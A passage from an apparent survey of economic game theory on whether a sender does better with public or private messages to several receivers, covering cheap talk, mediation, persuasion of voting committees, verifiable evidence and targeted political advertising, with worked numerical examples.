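Goltsman and Pavlov conclude that if the receivers are extreme on average, meaning that |b̄| is at least 1/4, a public message conveys nothing and the sender does at least as well with private messages. If the receivers are moderate on average but polarised, with large biases in opposite directions, the sender prefers to speak in public. If they are moderate and fairly similar, either channel may be better, and if they are identical, the channel makes no difference.

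The ambiguous cases arise because the number of intervals changes in jumps. When all the games allow the same number of intervals, the loss grows with the square of the bias, so two receivers with the average bias lose less in total than one receiver with a smaller bias and another with a larger one. The bottom row of the table is an example. But a private channel may allow more intervals than the public one. With no bias toward the officer, the adviser prefers to speak in public when b₂ is between about 0.204 and 0.289, but just below 0.204 he prefers private messages again. Goltsman and Pavlov find that the ranking keeps alternating as b₂ shrinks.

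McLean's mutual subversion cannot occur in this model. The adviser can be partly honest in private with both receivers only if both biases are below 1/4 in size. Their average is then also below 1/4 in size, so some honesty is possible in public too.

### A public announcement followed by private detail

A sender who has both channels can ignore one of them, so he can still achieve anything he could with either alone. Goltsman and Pavlov show that he can sometimes do better by using both.

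Suppose the adviser has no bias toward the officer and a bias of 1/4 toward the director. He first announces publicly whether the wear is above or below 0.268. If it is below, he tells the officer the exact figure in private. If it is above, he says nothing more.

The director can believe the announcement because exaggerating would also make the officer respond in a way the adviser doesn't want. When the wear is 0.268, the adviser would like the director to think the plant is in worse condition. But if he announces "above", the officer will cut the running hours by 0.634, the midpoint of the upper range, when the adviser and the officer both want a cut of 0.268. At this cutoff, the adviser's gain from the director's response exactly offsets his loss from the officer's. When the wear is lower, the gain is smaller than the loss.

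He could not achieve this with private messages alone, because he would tell the officer the truth and the director "above". The public announcement prevents this because both of them hear it. The arrangement also works only if he tells the officer nothing more after announcing "above". If he always gave the officer the exact figure, the announcement would affect only the director, and his bias toward the director is too large for her to believe him.

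This silence is the weak point, because once he has announced "above", both he and the officer would be better off if he told her the rest, and nothing stops him from telephoning her. Goltsman and Pavlov acknowledge that such an equilibrium may seem unnatural, but they study which outcomes are possible and leave aside which ones people would reach.

It can even help to treat identical receivers differently. If the adviser's bias is 1/4 toward both women, neither public nor private messages alone convey anything. But he can announce publicly whether the wear is extreme (below 0.068 or above 0.979) or moderate, and privately tell only the officer which extreme it is. If the wear is moderate and he pretends that it is very high, the officer raises her figure from 0.52 to 0.99. The director hears only "extreme", infers that the wear is more likely to be very low, and cuts her figure from 0.52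 to 0.26. For the adviser, the gain from the officer's change and the loss from the director's roughly balance. The officer's loss falls from 100 to about 75, and the director's to about 93.

Goltsman and Pavlov give a more natural version, in which a firm meets its lender only when business is very good or very bad. The shareholders can see when a meeting takes place but can't hear what the firm says. The firm's silence toward its shareholders is easier to believe here because there are many of them and it has no way to speak to them privately.

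### What a neutral mediator adds

A mediator in these models has no information of her own about the state and cannot compel anyone. She hears the sender's report in confidence, then privately recommends an action to each receiver, following a rule that everyone knows. The rule may involve randomness, which can make her more useful than direct conversation.

If the director is the only principal and the bias is 1/4, she would learn nothing from the adviser directly. Suppose he instead tells a mediator whether the wear is above 1/6. If it isn't, the mediator stays silent. If it is, the mediator tells the director "high" nine times out of ten and otherwise stays silent.

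When the director hears "high", she sets a budget of 7/12, the midpoint of the range from 1/6 to 1. When she hears nothing, the wear is probably low, but the mediator may have withheld a "high". She weighs both possibilities and sets a budget of 1/4. An adviser who finds a wear of exactly 1/6 wants 5/12, which is halfway between these budgets, so he has no reason to lie. If the mediator passed on every message, silence would lead to a budget of only 1/12, and he would say "high" to avoid it. Withholding some "high" messages raises the budget that follows a low report, so he is more willing to be honest. This honesty helps the director more than the missed messages hurt her, and her loss falls from 100 to 75.

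*Noisy talk* (Blume, Board and Kawamura, 2007) studies this effect in a channel that sometimes accidentally garbles messages. For almost every bias below 1/2, a small amount of noise allows an equilibrium that is better for both sides than any possible without noise. The right amount achieves as much as any mediator could, leaving the receiver with a loss of 400b(1 − b) on the scale used here. The improvement is often slight. For a bias of 0.1, the receiver's loss falls from 37 to 36. The improvement matters more for biases between 1/4 and 1/2, where direct talk conveys nothing.

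With two receivers, Goltsman and Pavlov find that when both biases point in the same direction and are below 1/2 in size, the best mediation consists of a separate noisy private channel for each. The mediator gains nothing by linking what the two receivers hear. The same is true if one of the biases is zero, which makes it possible to compare all the arrangements for the adviser with biases of 0 and 1/4:

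| Arrangement | Officer's loss | Director's loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private messages | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Public message | 44 | 44 | 87.5 |
| Public announcement, then private detail | 39 | 41 | 80 |
| Mediator | 0 | 75 | 75 |

The adviser likes each arrangement better than the one above it. The officer does best with private messages or the mediator, since both give her the exact figure. The director does best with the announcement followed by private detail, even though she doesn't receive the detail. The director loses far more under the mediator, who is the best choice for the group.

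When the biases point in opposite directions, linking the receivers can help. If the biases cancel exactly, a public message reveals everything without a mediator. In an intermediate case with biases of 1/40 and −11/40, an announcement followed by private detail leaves a total loss of about 83, compared with 89.5 for the best separate mediators and 87.5 for the best mediator who makes her recommendations publicly. Goltsman and Pavlov do not know the best possible arrangement for this case.

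The players can sometimes do without an outside mediator by making each receiver part of the channel between the sender and the other receiver. Suppose the officer gives the director a list of random code numbers, one for each message the adviser might send. She gives the adviser sometimes the same list and sometimes a dummy, without telling him which. He sends the director the number for his message. If his list was a dummy, the number matches nothing on the director's list, and the director can't tell which message he meant. The officer learns nothing about the wear from helping. Goltsman and Pavlov prove that such a conversation can reproduce the best mediation when both biases point the same way and are below 1/2 in size.

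### When mediation can work at all

Dai and Merotto (2026), in *When Is Mediated Communication Possible?*, ask when a mediator can get informed people to share any information. Every player in their model knows something about itself and also takes an action, so there is no single sender. Each player wants to raise its action when the others raise theirs. Their main example is a group of competing firms that report confidentially to an intermediary, which recommends a price to each.

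If each firm privately knows its own costs, no mediator can help. A firm charges more when its costs are higher, and also when it expects its rivals to charge more. If the mediator's recommendations contained any information, firms that reported high costs would therefore face higher rival prices on average. But firms with low costs benefit most from high rival prices, because they earn a larger margin on every customer who switches to them. They would gain the most from claiming high costs, so nobody could rely on the reports.

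If each firm instead privately knows how strong its demand is, mediation may work. Firms with strong demand charge more and gain more from high rival prices. But every firm that sells above cost wants its rivals to charge more, so in a public exchange each would send whichever message raised the others' prices most, and nobody would learn anything. A mediator can make it worthwhile for a firm to admit weak demand by giving it better information about its rivals. A public exchange can't offer this reward, because every firm hears the same messages whatever it says.

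The reward is large enough only if the weakest possible demand is far enough below the average. A firm with very weak demand has the least to gain from high rival prices, so it is the easiest to persuade to accept information instead. Dai and Merotto find that this condition is harder to satisfy when demand rises generally, common costs fall or the number of firms increases.

Whenever mediation conveys information, every firm expects to do at least as well as it would without communication, whatever its own demand. This comparison covers only the firms, because the customers who pay the recommended prices are not players in the model.

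## Persuading a committee when only some members need to agree

In the models so far, each receiver acts alone and the sender cares about every response. If the receivers vote on a joint decision, the sender may care only about the result, and under majority rule she can lose almost half the votes and still win. She can therefore privately tell some members a truth that loses their votes, which makes what she tells the others more believable.

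### A project and 101 voters

Suppose a promoter knows whether a project is good and wants a 101-member assembly to approve it either way. Each member initially thinks there is a 34% chance that it is good. After hearing from her, each votes for it if he thinks the chance is at least 50%, and the project passes with at least 51 votes. If the members hear nothing, they all vote against it.

With a public message and no commitment, the promoter cannot persuade the members. If any announcement won the vote, she would make it whether the project was good or bad. The members would learn nothing from it and would still put the chance that the project is good at 34%.

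If she can commit to a rule, she can copy the prosecutor who designs his own investigation. Of every 100 such projects, 34 are good and 66 are bad. She undertakes to announce "good" for all the good ones and for 34 of the bad ones. The chance that a project announced as "good" really is good is then

34 / (34 + 34) = 50%,

which is just enough for everyone to vote for it. She wins 68% of the time. If she announced "good" any more often, the chance would fall below 50% and she would lose every vote.

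Private messages let her win every time. When the project is good, she tells every member so. When it is bad, she picks 51 members at random and tells them that it is good, and tells the other 50 the truth. A member who hears "good" knows that he would certainly hear it about a good project, but would hear it about a bad one only 51 times in 101. For him, the chance that the project is good is

0.34 / (0.34 + 0.66 × 51/101) = 50.5%,

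so he votes for it. A good project gets 101 votes and a bad one gets exactly 51.

The members pay for her success. Suppose each of them gains 1 if the assembly approves a good project and loses 1 if it approves a bad one. If they knew the truth, they would each get 0.34 on average. With no information they reject everything and get 0, and the public rule also leaves them with 0.34 − 0.34 = 0. Under the private scheme they get 0.34 − 0.66 = −0.32, although 50 of them hear the truth about every bad project. (The scheme depends on their not comparing messages.)

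*Persuading Strategic Voters* (Kerman, Herings and Karos, 2020) gives the probability that a sender who can commit wins the k votes she needs out of n. If the prior chance is p, this probability is 2p with public messages and p(n + k)/k with private ones, both capped at 1. For a bare majority of a large assembly, the private probability is close to 3p.

### Telling the truth to members she doesn't need

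The promoter doesn't have to commit to the private scheme. Salcedo (2019), in *Persuading part of an audience*, obtains it from cheap talk, using the example of a politician who reaches voters through targeted advertisements. When the project is bad, 51 votes win and the other 50 are surplus. The promoter doesn't care what the surplus members hear, so she is willing to tell them the truth. She wins whether the project is good or bad, so she cannot gain by changing any of her messages. A public message persuades all of these members or none of them, so it leaves no surplus audience.

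The sender can achieve more when she needs fewer votes. If she needs a fraction γ of the members, and each of them requires a chance of at least 50%, the scheme works when the prior chance exceeds γ/(1 + γ). That threshold is about 33% for a simple majority, 40% for a two-thirds majority, and 9% if one member in ten is enough. Under unanimity she needs every member, and she wins no more often with private messages than with public ones. Salcedo also mentions a job applicant who approaches many employers and needs only one offer.

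He applies the same idea to the model in which the state is a number and the sender wants a higher action than the receivers do. If her bias were above 1/4 and she cared about all the receivers, she could not credibly tell them anything. But if she cares only about the few who take the highest actions, she can tell most of her audience nearly the exact state and mislead the rest. With a large enough audience, this works for any bias.

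Commitment still helps when the prior chance is too low for the cheap-talk scheme. The table shows how often the promoter can win with 101 members:

| Channel | Can she commit? | Prior chance 34% | Prior chance 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | No | 0 | 0 |
| Public | Yes | 68% | 60% |
| Private | No | 100% | 0 |
| Private | Yes | 100% | 89% |

If a project has a 30% chance of being good, a promoter who always tells 51 members that a bad project is good would leave them thinking the chance is only 46%. A promoter who can commit solves this by sometimes telling everyone that a bad project is bad. Without commitment she would never do so, because she could always win by convincing 51 members instead.

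### Coordinated messages and decisive votes

Private messages work this well only if the sender coordinates them. In an example from Kerman and colleagues, a government needs two votes out of three to ban cars on certain days, and the members think the ban has a 30% chance of being beneficial. With a public rule, the government wins 60% of the time. If it instead draws each member's message independently, with the same chance of a false "good" as in the public rule, it wins only 58% of the time. This is because when the ban is harmful, just one member hears "good" 42% of the time, and one vote is not enough. If the government makes sure that either two members or none hear "good" about a harmful ban, it wins 75% of the time.

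*Bayesian Persuasion with Multiple Receivers* (Wang, 2015) finds that private persuasion never makes the sender better off than public persuasion. *Discriminatory Persuasion* (Chan, Li and Wang, 2015) attributes this to the independence of the private messages in the first paper's model.

Coordination creates a different problem if the members care about the committee's decision, not just about voting in line with their own beliefs. A member's vote changes the decision only when the others are evenly split, so he should consider what a split would imply about the project. In the promoter's scheme, a good project gets 101 votes, and no single vote changes the decision. A bad one gets exactly 51, so each member who heard "good" casts a deciding vote. He should therefore vote against the project, even though he thinks it slightly more likely to be good than bad. Economists call this the *swing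 voter's curse*.

Kerman and colleagues show that the sender can avoid this by convincing one more member than she needs. If she needs 51 votes and tells 52 members that a bad project is good, no single vote can change the result, so nobody can gain by voting differently. When the prior chance that the project is good is 34%, she still wins every time, because a member who hears "good" puts that chance just above 50%. In small committees, convincing an extra member reduces her chance of winning. With five members, three votes needed and a prior chance of 1/3, she wins 89% of the time if members vote on their own beliefs, 75% if she convinces a fourth member, and 67% if her message is public. With three members and two votes needed, convincing an extra member means sending all three the same message, so private messages work no better than public ones.

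Chan and colleagues give the sender another way to gain, which works when some members are easier to convince than others. Suppose that a project is equally likely to be good or bad, and that three members require chances of 1/2, 2/3 and 4/5 before they will approve it. Two votes are needed. In public, the sender has to convince the second member, so she can announce "good" for only half of the bad projects. This raises the chance to 2/3, which is more than the first member requires. In private, she can use that excess to win the third member's vote on some occasions:

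| Members who hear "good" | If the project is good | If the project is bad |
|---|---|---|
| First and second | 60% | 50% |
| Second and third | 40% | 0 |
| First and third | 0 | 10% |
| None | 0 | 40% |

The first member hears "good" equally often about good and bad projects, so he still puts the chance that the project is good at 1/2. The second hears it twice as often about good projects as about bad ones, and the third four times as often, which raises their estimates to exactly the 2/3 and 4/5 they require. Bad projects now pass 60% of the time instead of 50%. A member who hears "good" is always decisive, whether the project is good or bad, so he learns nothing more about the project by considering when his vote matters.

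*Pivotal persuasion* (Chan, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) assumes that members personally lose something by voting in favour. It finds that those who lose less vote for the wrong decision more often, much as the first member does in the table. The working-paper version (2018) adds that the sender cannot win every time if no member would approve the project on his own without persuasion. The promoter's 52-member scheme would fail in this model, because nobody would accept a personal loss to cast a vote that never matters.

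### Public messages to a divided committee

The promoter's public message is weak partly because all the members want the same thing. If they disagree, a sender can win different majorities with different public messages. Alonso and Câmara (2016), in *Persuading Voters*, study a politician who designs a public test of a policy and wants the voters to approve it whatever the result. In their example there are three voters and three equally likely states, and two votes are enough:

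| | State a | State b | State c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter A | 1.1 | −1 | −1 |
| Voter B | −1 | 1.1 | −1 |
| Voter C | −1 | −1 | 1.1 |

With no information, each voter expects to lose 0.3 and votes against the policy. If they all knew the state, the two losers would outvote the winner. But suppose the test rules out one of the two false states, chosen at random. If it rules out state c, voters A and B each have an even chance of gaining 1.1 or losing 1, so they approve the policy and outvote C. Ruling out a or b produces a different majority in the same way, so the policy always passes, and each voter loses 0.3 on average.

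This is an extreme case of a general result. Under simple majority rule, the politician's influence never makes a majority of voters better off, and it makes a majority strictly worse off whenever she targets different winning coalitions. A majority can be worse off even if all the voters would agree once they knew the state, because they may still differ in how much certainty they require.

The voters can protect themselves by requiring more votes. In the example, a unanimity rule would block the policy, because the three payoffs add up to −0.9 in every state, so the voters can never all want it. Each would then get 0 instead of −0.3. Alonso and Câmara show that a stricter rule can also force the politician to design a more informative test. If the voters rank the states in the same order and would agree once they knew the state, they all prefer unanimity to any other rule.

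In the three-voter example, every announcement wins the politician two votes, so she would have no reason to lie about the test result even if she could. A public message can therefore help a sender without commitment if it lets her choose between groups that disagree.

### When the chair can lie about the test

Du and colleagues study this possibility for a committee chair who publicly chooses a test of a project and privately learns its result, which she can misreport. She then decides whether to propose the project, at a small cost, and what to tell the members. Each member usually votes in his own interest, but with a small probability he votes at random.

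Their first theorem is that, for any given test, the chair can achieve in public every outcome that she can achieve in private. In private, she would send each member whichever message was most persuasive, so each member learns from his message only that she has proposed the project. She can achieve the same outcomes in public by making an announcement that everyone ignores.

The second theorem applies when everyone's payoff changes linearly with the state. It concerns *conflicting allies*, two members who would each accept the project under some beliefs that also make the chair want it, but who would not both accept under any belief. Public messages are strictly better for the chair under some prior beliefs and costs if the committee has such a pair, and never strictly better if it doesn't.

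In a numerical example with two members, the state is the chair's gain from the project and is equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 1. One member gains the state minus 0.6, so he accepts if he expects the state to be at least 0.6. The other gains 0.4 minus the state, so he accepts if he expects the state to be at most 0.4. One vote is enough for approval, and the cost of proposing is negligible.

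The chair wants to launch the project whenever the state is above 0. But if the members knew only that the state was above 0, they would expect it to be 0.5, and both would refuse. With private messages, one of her best options is to propose the project only when the state is above 0.2. The members then expect a state of 0.6, which is enough for the first member to accept, and the chair's average payoff is 0.24.

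In public, she can use a test that separates states between 0.15 and 0.65 from the other positive ones. The average is 0.4 in the first group and 0.6 in the second, so either announcement wins exactly one vote and she has no reason to misreport the result. She launches the project whenever the state is above 0 and gets 0.25. In private, she would tell each member whatever would win his vote, so neither would believe her.

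In this theorem, "better" means better for the chair. With the private arrangement above, the first member gets 0 on average and the second loses 0.08. With public messages, each loses 0.05, so the second member is better off and the first is worse off, while their combined loss rises from 0.08 to 0.10. Both would get 0 if the chair never proposed anything.

The advantage of publicity can depend on members sometimes voting randomly by mistake. If five votes are enough and the conflict between two allies only determines whether the project has six supporters or seven, the seventh matters only when other supporters vote against the project by mistake, so the advantage disappears as mistakes become very rare. For publicity to help even then, there must be two ranges of beliefs at which the chair and enough members want the project, separated by a range at which too few members do.

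### Why the results conflict

Du and colleagues' first theorem seems to contradict Salcedo's scheme, in which private messages win every vote and public ones win none. In both models, the sender cannot commit to honest reporting. The difference comes from the random votes that Du and colleagues add to rule out equilibria where everyone votes the same way because no single vote matters. In Salcedo's scheme, random votes would also give the promoter a reason to lie to the surplus members.

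Suppose each of the 101 members votes the wrong way 1% of the time. If the project is bad and the promoter tells exactly 51 members that it is good, a single mistake can defeat it, and it passes only about 73% of the time. It passes about 94% of the time if she lies to 52 members and about 99% if she lies to 53. Each further lie helps a little, so she would tell all 101 members that the project is good, and they would have no reason to believe her.

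This argument holds whether members care about the decision or only about their own votes. Salcedo extends his results to senders who can commit and to senders who care about the state, but the surplus votes still have no value in either extension.

Commitment would remove the promoter's temptation to lie to everyone, but mistakes would still be a problem if the members cared about the decision. Under the 52-member scheme, a member who hears "good" about a bad project would be decisive about 21% of the time. If the project were good, he would almost never be decisive, because about 50 of the others would have to make mistakes at once. He should therefore vote against it. The three-member scheme with different thresholds is more robust, because members are often decisive about good projects too, and small mistakes would require only small adjustments. This is consistent with the contrast Du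 and colleagues draw between their work and that of Chan and colleagues, in which private communication is better for a sender with full commitment, while public communication is at least as good for one who can lie about the result.

Salcedo's scheme can work without commitment, despite occasional mistakes, if the promoter is slightly reluctant to lie and members vote on their own beliefs. Suppose that, perhaps because she dislikes lying, she sends a false message only if it raises her chance of winning by at least 1 percentage point. When the project is bad, she would stop after lying to 53 members, since one more lie would help slightly less than that. If the prior chance that the project is good is 35%, a member who heard "good" would raise that estimate to 50.6% and vote for the project. The promoter's reluctance to lie would make her credible enough to get 99% of bad projects approved.

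## Claims that can be proved: public and private evidence

A sender who dislikes lying will still lie if the gain is large enough. When his claims rest on documents, measurements or logs and the receiver asks to see them, he can't lie, but he can still choose what to show. The economist Frédéric Koessler notes in his 2007 lecture slides on persuasion games that a third party can certify a firm's debts, a car's maintenance history or a doctor's degree, but usually not tastes or intentions. Certifiable evidence reverses several of the results on public and private cheap talk.

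### Why silence counts as bad news

Suppose repairing the plant costs 10, 20, 30, 40 or 50 thousand dollars, all equally likely. The adviser has a contractor's quote that he can withhold but not alter, and he wants the largest budget he can get. As in the earlier budget model, the director sets the budget at the average of the costs she considers possible.

If the adviser never showed the quote, she would always budget 30. He would then do better to show a quote for 40 or 50. But once she knows that he shows those, she expects less when he shows nothing:

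| Costs about which the adviser stays silent | Budget after silence | Quotes he would rather show |
|---|---|---|
| All five | 30 | 40 and 50 |
| 10, 20 and 30 | 20 | 30 |
| 10 and 20 | 15 | 20 |
| 10 | 10 | None |

In the end he shows every quote except possibly the lowest, and the director infers from silence that the cost is 10. The same argument applied to Sally's certificate. Economists call it *unraveling* and usually trace it to papers that Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom published in 1981.

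Vagueness doesn't help the adviser either. If he proves only that the repair costs at least 20, the director can assume that it costs exactly 20, since he would have proved a higher figure if he could. Koessler's slides show more generally that if the sender always wants a higher action and can prove every state, this sceptical reading supports an equilibrium in which the receiver learns everything. Full revelation is the only equilibrium outcome if her losses grow ever faster as her action moves away from the right one, as in the budget models.

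### Where the argument breaks down

The director has to know that the adviser has a quote. Suppose half the time he has none. An adviser with a quote for 10 or 20 can then pass for one who has nothing to show. Silence leads to a budget of about 25.7, so he shows quotes for 30 or more and hides the rest. Customers often face this uncertainty. *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (Milgrom, 2008) describes a furnace salesman with a chart showing that one model has a lower projected lifetime cost. A customer who doesn't know what other figures the salesman has can't tell whether their absence from the chart means anything.

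Showing the evidence also has to be free, or nearly so. If it costs the adviser the equivalent of 6 thousand dollars of budget, the last step of the unraveling fails, because he would net 14 by proving a cost of 20 but get 15 by staying silent.

The director also needs to know what the adviser wants. Suppose the adviser is equally likely to want the largest budget or the smallest. One who wants a large budget hides quotes for 10 and 20, and one who wants a small budget hides quotes for 40 and 50. The average cost when a quote is missing is therefore 30, and both kinds of adviser can keep hiding the quotes they dislike.

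Finally, unraveling requires a response that improves with each further piece of good news. A budget can increase this way, but a yes-or-no decision may not change. If the director would release a fixed sum anyway, an adviser who wants the money gains nothing by proving that the plant needs it. The director then has no reason to treat his silence as bad news.

Evidence can even leave a receiver worse off. In a three-state example from Koessler's slides, a cheap-talk sender can credibly identify the third state while leaving the first two indistinguishable. If he can prove the state, he prefers to prove the first and leave the second and third indistinguishable, which lowers the receiver's average payoff from 3.33 to 2.67.

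### Two receivers and an inspection report

*Lobbying with two audiences* (Koessler, 2008) adds certificates to Farrell and Gibbons's model. Mutual discipline is then impossible, but mutual subversion can be stronger than McLean found in cheap talk, because the sender may be able to reveal the whole truth in private but not in public.

To illustrate both results, suppose the adviser in the two-state plant example now has an inspection report that proves whether the plant needs repair. Under mutual discipline, with payoffs of (5, −2) from the director and (−2, 5) from the officer, neither woman could believe him in private without proof.

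With the report, both private channels can convey the truth. He shows it to the director if the plant needs repair, and she takes silence to mean that it is sound. He shows it to the officer if the plant is sound, and she takes silence to mean that it needs repair. Each learns the truth without needing the other to be present. The report makes full honesty possible both in private and in public with the payoffs from any of the five cases that Farrell and Gibbons distinguish.

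A private channel now fails only if the sender wants the receiver to make the wrong decision in both states. For example, a saboteur advising a plant's director might want her to waste money on the plant if it is sound and neglect it if it is damaged. He would hide a report of damage if she took silence to mean that the plant was sound, and hide a report that it was sound if she took silence to mean that it was damaged.

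This explains why mutual discipline disappears. If both private channels fail, the sender wants both receivers to be wrong in both states, so he has no reason to be honest when he addresses them together. Publicity can still help one of them. If the saboteur loses 1 when the director decides correctly but gains 3 when the officer does, he will tell both the truth in public.

Mutual subversion requires different payoffs. Let the adviser's be (1, −3) with the director and (−3, 1) with the officer. He still always wants the money and never wants a closure, but a correct decision he dislikes now hurts him more than one he likes helps him. The private arrangement still works, because he gets −2 in total whatever the plant's condition, and hiding the report from the woman he would normally show it to would lower this to −3.

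That arrangement depends on the two women drawing opposite conclusions from silence. In public, they both see the same silence, so they must hold the same belief about the plant. With the receivers' payoffs used earlier, the director releases the money if she thinks the chance that the plant needs repair is above 1/4, and the officer closes the plant if she thinks it is above 3/4. Publishing the report would bring the adviser −2 in either state, which he compares with what silence would bring:

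| Chance of needed repair that both infer from silence | Their response | Adviser's payoff if the plant needs repair | Adviser's payoff if the plant is sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/4 | Withhold money, leave plant open | 0 | −2 |
| Between 1/4 and 3/4 | Release money, leave plant open | 1 | 1 |
| Above 3/4 | Release money, close plant | −2 | 0 |

Whatever the receivers infer from silence, the adviser prefers it in at least one state, so they cannot count on him to publish the report. They could deter him by withholding the money and closing the plant whenever he said nothing. But no single belief would justify both decisions, because withholding the money requires a chance below 1/4 and closing the plant requires a chance above 3/4. If instead the officer acted on a slight suspicion and the director needed near-certainty, a belief in between would justify both decisions, and the adviser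 would be honest in public too. Koessler stresses the role of the requirement that the receivers share a belief, which also applies after unexpected messages.

Koessler finds that the sender is always better off in public in cases of mutual subversion, but may prefer either channel in other cases. Under mutual subversion, the adviser can still publish the report and get what full honesty would have brought him in private, so he hides it only when hiding it pays more. If the two states are equally likely and he stays silent, he gets 1 instead of −2, while each receiver's average payoff falls from 2 to 1.5. This comparison assumes that the receivers are sceptical in private. At even odds, they could also ignore his silence there and follow their defaults, which would be just as good for him.

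### True advertisements for different voters

A sender who says only true things can still mislead two audiences by telling each a different part of the truth. *Targeted Advertising in Elections* (Titova, 2025) studies a challenger who knows what policy he would bring about and wants to defeat the status quo. Policies lie on a scale from −1 (left) to 1 (right), with the status quo at 0, and voters initially consider every policy equally likely. The challenger can name any range that contains his true policy.

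In her main example, left voters' ideal policy is −0.2 and right voters' is 0.4. Each voter's loss is the squared distance between the policy and her ideal. The challenger needs both groups to win. If voters knew his policy, left voters would accept it only between −0.4 and 0, and right voters only between 0 and 0.8, so he would almost never win.

Being vague in public doesn't help him. If a voter's ideal is v, replacing the status quo with policy x changes her payoff by

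v² − (x − v)² = 2vx − x².

Left voters, whose v is negative, can therefore gain on average only if they expect x to be negative, and right voters only if they expect it to be positive. A public message gives both groups the same expectation, so it cannot lead both to vote for him.

In private, he can tell left voters that his policy is between −0.4 and 0.2, and right voters that it is between −0.4 and 0.8, whenever these statements are true. Left voters then expect a policy of −0.1, and their expected loss is 0.04, the same as under the status quo. Right voters are also indifferent, by the same calculation, and indifferent voters approve. He therefore wins whenever his policy is between −0.4 and 0.2, which happens 30% of the time. Each time, unless the policy is exactly 0, one group has voted for a policy it likes less than the status quo.

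Unraveling doesn't stop the challenger because a vote is a yes-or-no decision. If his policy is −0.2, he could prove to left voters that it is exactly what they want. But the vaguer message already wins their votes, so he has no reason to be more precise, and they can't assume that he is being vague because his policy is bad for them. This is the best equilibrium for the challenger. In some others, voters read every vague message sceptically and he loses.

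An electorate under simple majority rule illustrates Titova's general result. If 40% of voters are on the left, 20% want exactly the status quo and 40% are on the right, the challenger can win with private messages but never with public ones. If more than half want the status quo, he loses either way. If more than half are on one side of it, he can win with public messages alone. Polarisation helps him, because voters further from the status quo are less satisfied with it and accept a wider range of alternatives. In the main example, when the ideal of voters on the right moves from 0.4 to 0.5, his chance of winning rises from 30% to about 34%.

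A ban on false advertising would not affect this campaign, since both statements are true. Titova instead recommends publishing all the advertisements. In the example, everyone would then know that the policy was between −0.4 and 0.2. Left voters would still approve, but right voters would expect −0.1 and reject it. Voters could still make mistakes because their information would be incomplete, but Titova argues that sharing the same belief would be enough for them to make the right choice collectively.

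Her argument applies most directly when only one side advertises privately. She cites work in which evenly matched candidates reveal everything whether they advertise publicly or privately. *Persuasion through Selective Disclosure* (Hoffmann, Inderst and Ottaviani, 2019) studies firms and political campaigns that use personal information about each receiver to choose what to disclose. It finds that this can benefit both senders and receivers, depending on how much the senders compete, whether receivers are wary of the data collection and whether firms can personalise prices. So selective disclosure isn't harmful in itself, and banning it could remove useful information as well as misleading advertisements.

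### The effect of a publicity rule

Titova also points out that her challenger could not win if his advertisements were cheap talk, because neither group would believe him. (Salcedo's scheme of telling surplus voters the truth is not available here, because Titova assumes that voters with the same ideal all act alike.) A rule that made all messages public would therefore affect the same sender differently depending on whether he could prove his claims:

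| Sender | Effect of the rule if claims cannot be checked | Effect of the rule if claims can be proved |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser with payoffs (5, −2) and (−2, 5) | Full honesty becomes possible | None: full honesty is possible either way |
| Adviser with payoffs (1, −3) and (−3, 1) | None: honesty is impossible either way | Full honesty becomes impossible |
| Titova's challenger | None: he loses either way | His best chance of winning falls from 30% to 0 |

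The argument that publicity makes senders more honest is therefore strongest for forecasts, intentions and other claims that nobody can document. When documents exist, receivers may learn as much by asking for them privately, if they know what to ask for and what the sender wants. Publicity can then leave them with less information, as it does with the second adviser, or protect them from selective evidence, as it does with the challenger.

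Many real reports contain both claims that can be proved and claims that can't. The plant's adviser can prove last year's repair costs with invoices, but he can't prove that he intends to spend next year's budget on repairs.

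## When receivers compare messages, and when a public message hides its meaning

Titova's remedy for targeted advertising is to publish all the advertisements. Receivers can sometimes get the same effect without a publication rule by showing each other the sender's private messages.

Suppose the finance director and the safety officer always exchange the adviser's letters before they act, and he knows it. Both then see the same two letters, which are in effect one public message, so the results for public messages apply. An adviser with payoffs of (5, −2) and (−2, 5) can be honest with both women, although he could be honest with neither if they kept their letters private. An adviser with payoffs of (5, −2) and (1, 1) could be honest with the officer in private, but she can't trust him once the two women exchange letters.

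Whether the adviser gains by contradicting himself depends on how the two women respond. Suppose the adviser with payoffs of (5, −2) and (−2, 5) writes "repair" to the director and "sound" to the officer, and the two states are equally likely. If the women discard both letters and return to their earlier beliefs, the director releases the money and the officer leaves the plant open. The adviser then gets 5 instead of the 3 he would get from honesty, so he would contradict himself on purpose. The women can prevent this by treating a contradictory pair as if he had written "repair" to both. He then gets 3 if the plant needs repair and 0 if it is sound, so he does no better than by telling the truth.

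Only one recipient needs to see both letters, as long as everyone knows she does. If the officer gets a copy of the director's letter and relies on it instead of her own, the adviser can no longer mislead the director without misleading the officer too.

### Why receivers might not compare

In the plant model, neither woman cares what the other does, so neither has a particular reason to share her letter. If the adviser's private letters are meaningless, the women would learn nothing by comparing them and may as well ignore each other. But if they do, his letters stay meaningless. As Goltsman and Pavlov noted, every equilibrium of the private game therefore remains an equilibrium when the receivers can talk. To reach the honest equilibrium, all three people would have to change their expectations at once.

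A receiver may also have a reason to misreport. Suppose the director loses money whenever the plant closes. If the adviser tells her that the plant needs repair, she will tell the officer that he called it sound. The officer can work this out, so she will ignore the director's account and need to see the letter itself. Because a signed original is verifiable evidence, if the officer knows that it exists and the director won't show it, the officer can assume that it recommended repair.

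*Persuasion in Networks* (2024) models receivers who decide whether to pass a signal on, as people might share an advertisement that has persuaded them. The sender can address everyone publicly, or give the signal to a few selected people and let it spread. Someone who hears nothing cannot tell whether the sender stayed silent or the signal failed to reach him. A sender who doesn't mind risk prefers the public signal, unless the more sceptical receivers are sufficiently better connected than the others.

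### How often receivers need to compare

Receivers may compare messages only occasionally. Suppose that tailoring brings the sender a gain of g if nobody compares and costs him L if somebody does, and that they compare with probability q. On average, tailoring brings him

(1 − q)g − qL,

so it stops paying when q is at least g/(g + L). If g is 1 and L is 9, they need to compare only 10% of the time. (If he keeps the gain even when they expose him, q must be at least g/L, which is 11% here.)

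The cost L has to come from outside the cheap-talk model, for example from a fine, dismissal or lost business. Within the model, receivers can respond to a contradiction only by changing their beliefs and then their actions, and the plant example shows how little this achieves. The adviser with payoffs of (5, −2) and (−2, 5) gets 3 from honesty and 5 from contradictory letters that nobody compares, so g is 2. What he loses if they do compare depends on what they infer from the contradiction:

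| Chance of needed repair that both infer | Adviser's payoff if the plant needs repair | Adviser's payoff if the plant is sound |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1/4 | 0 | 3 |
| Between 1/4 and 3/4 | 5 | 5 |
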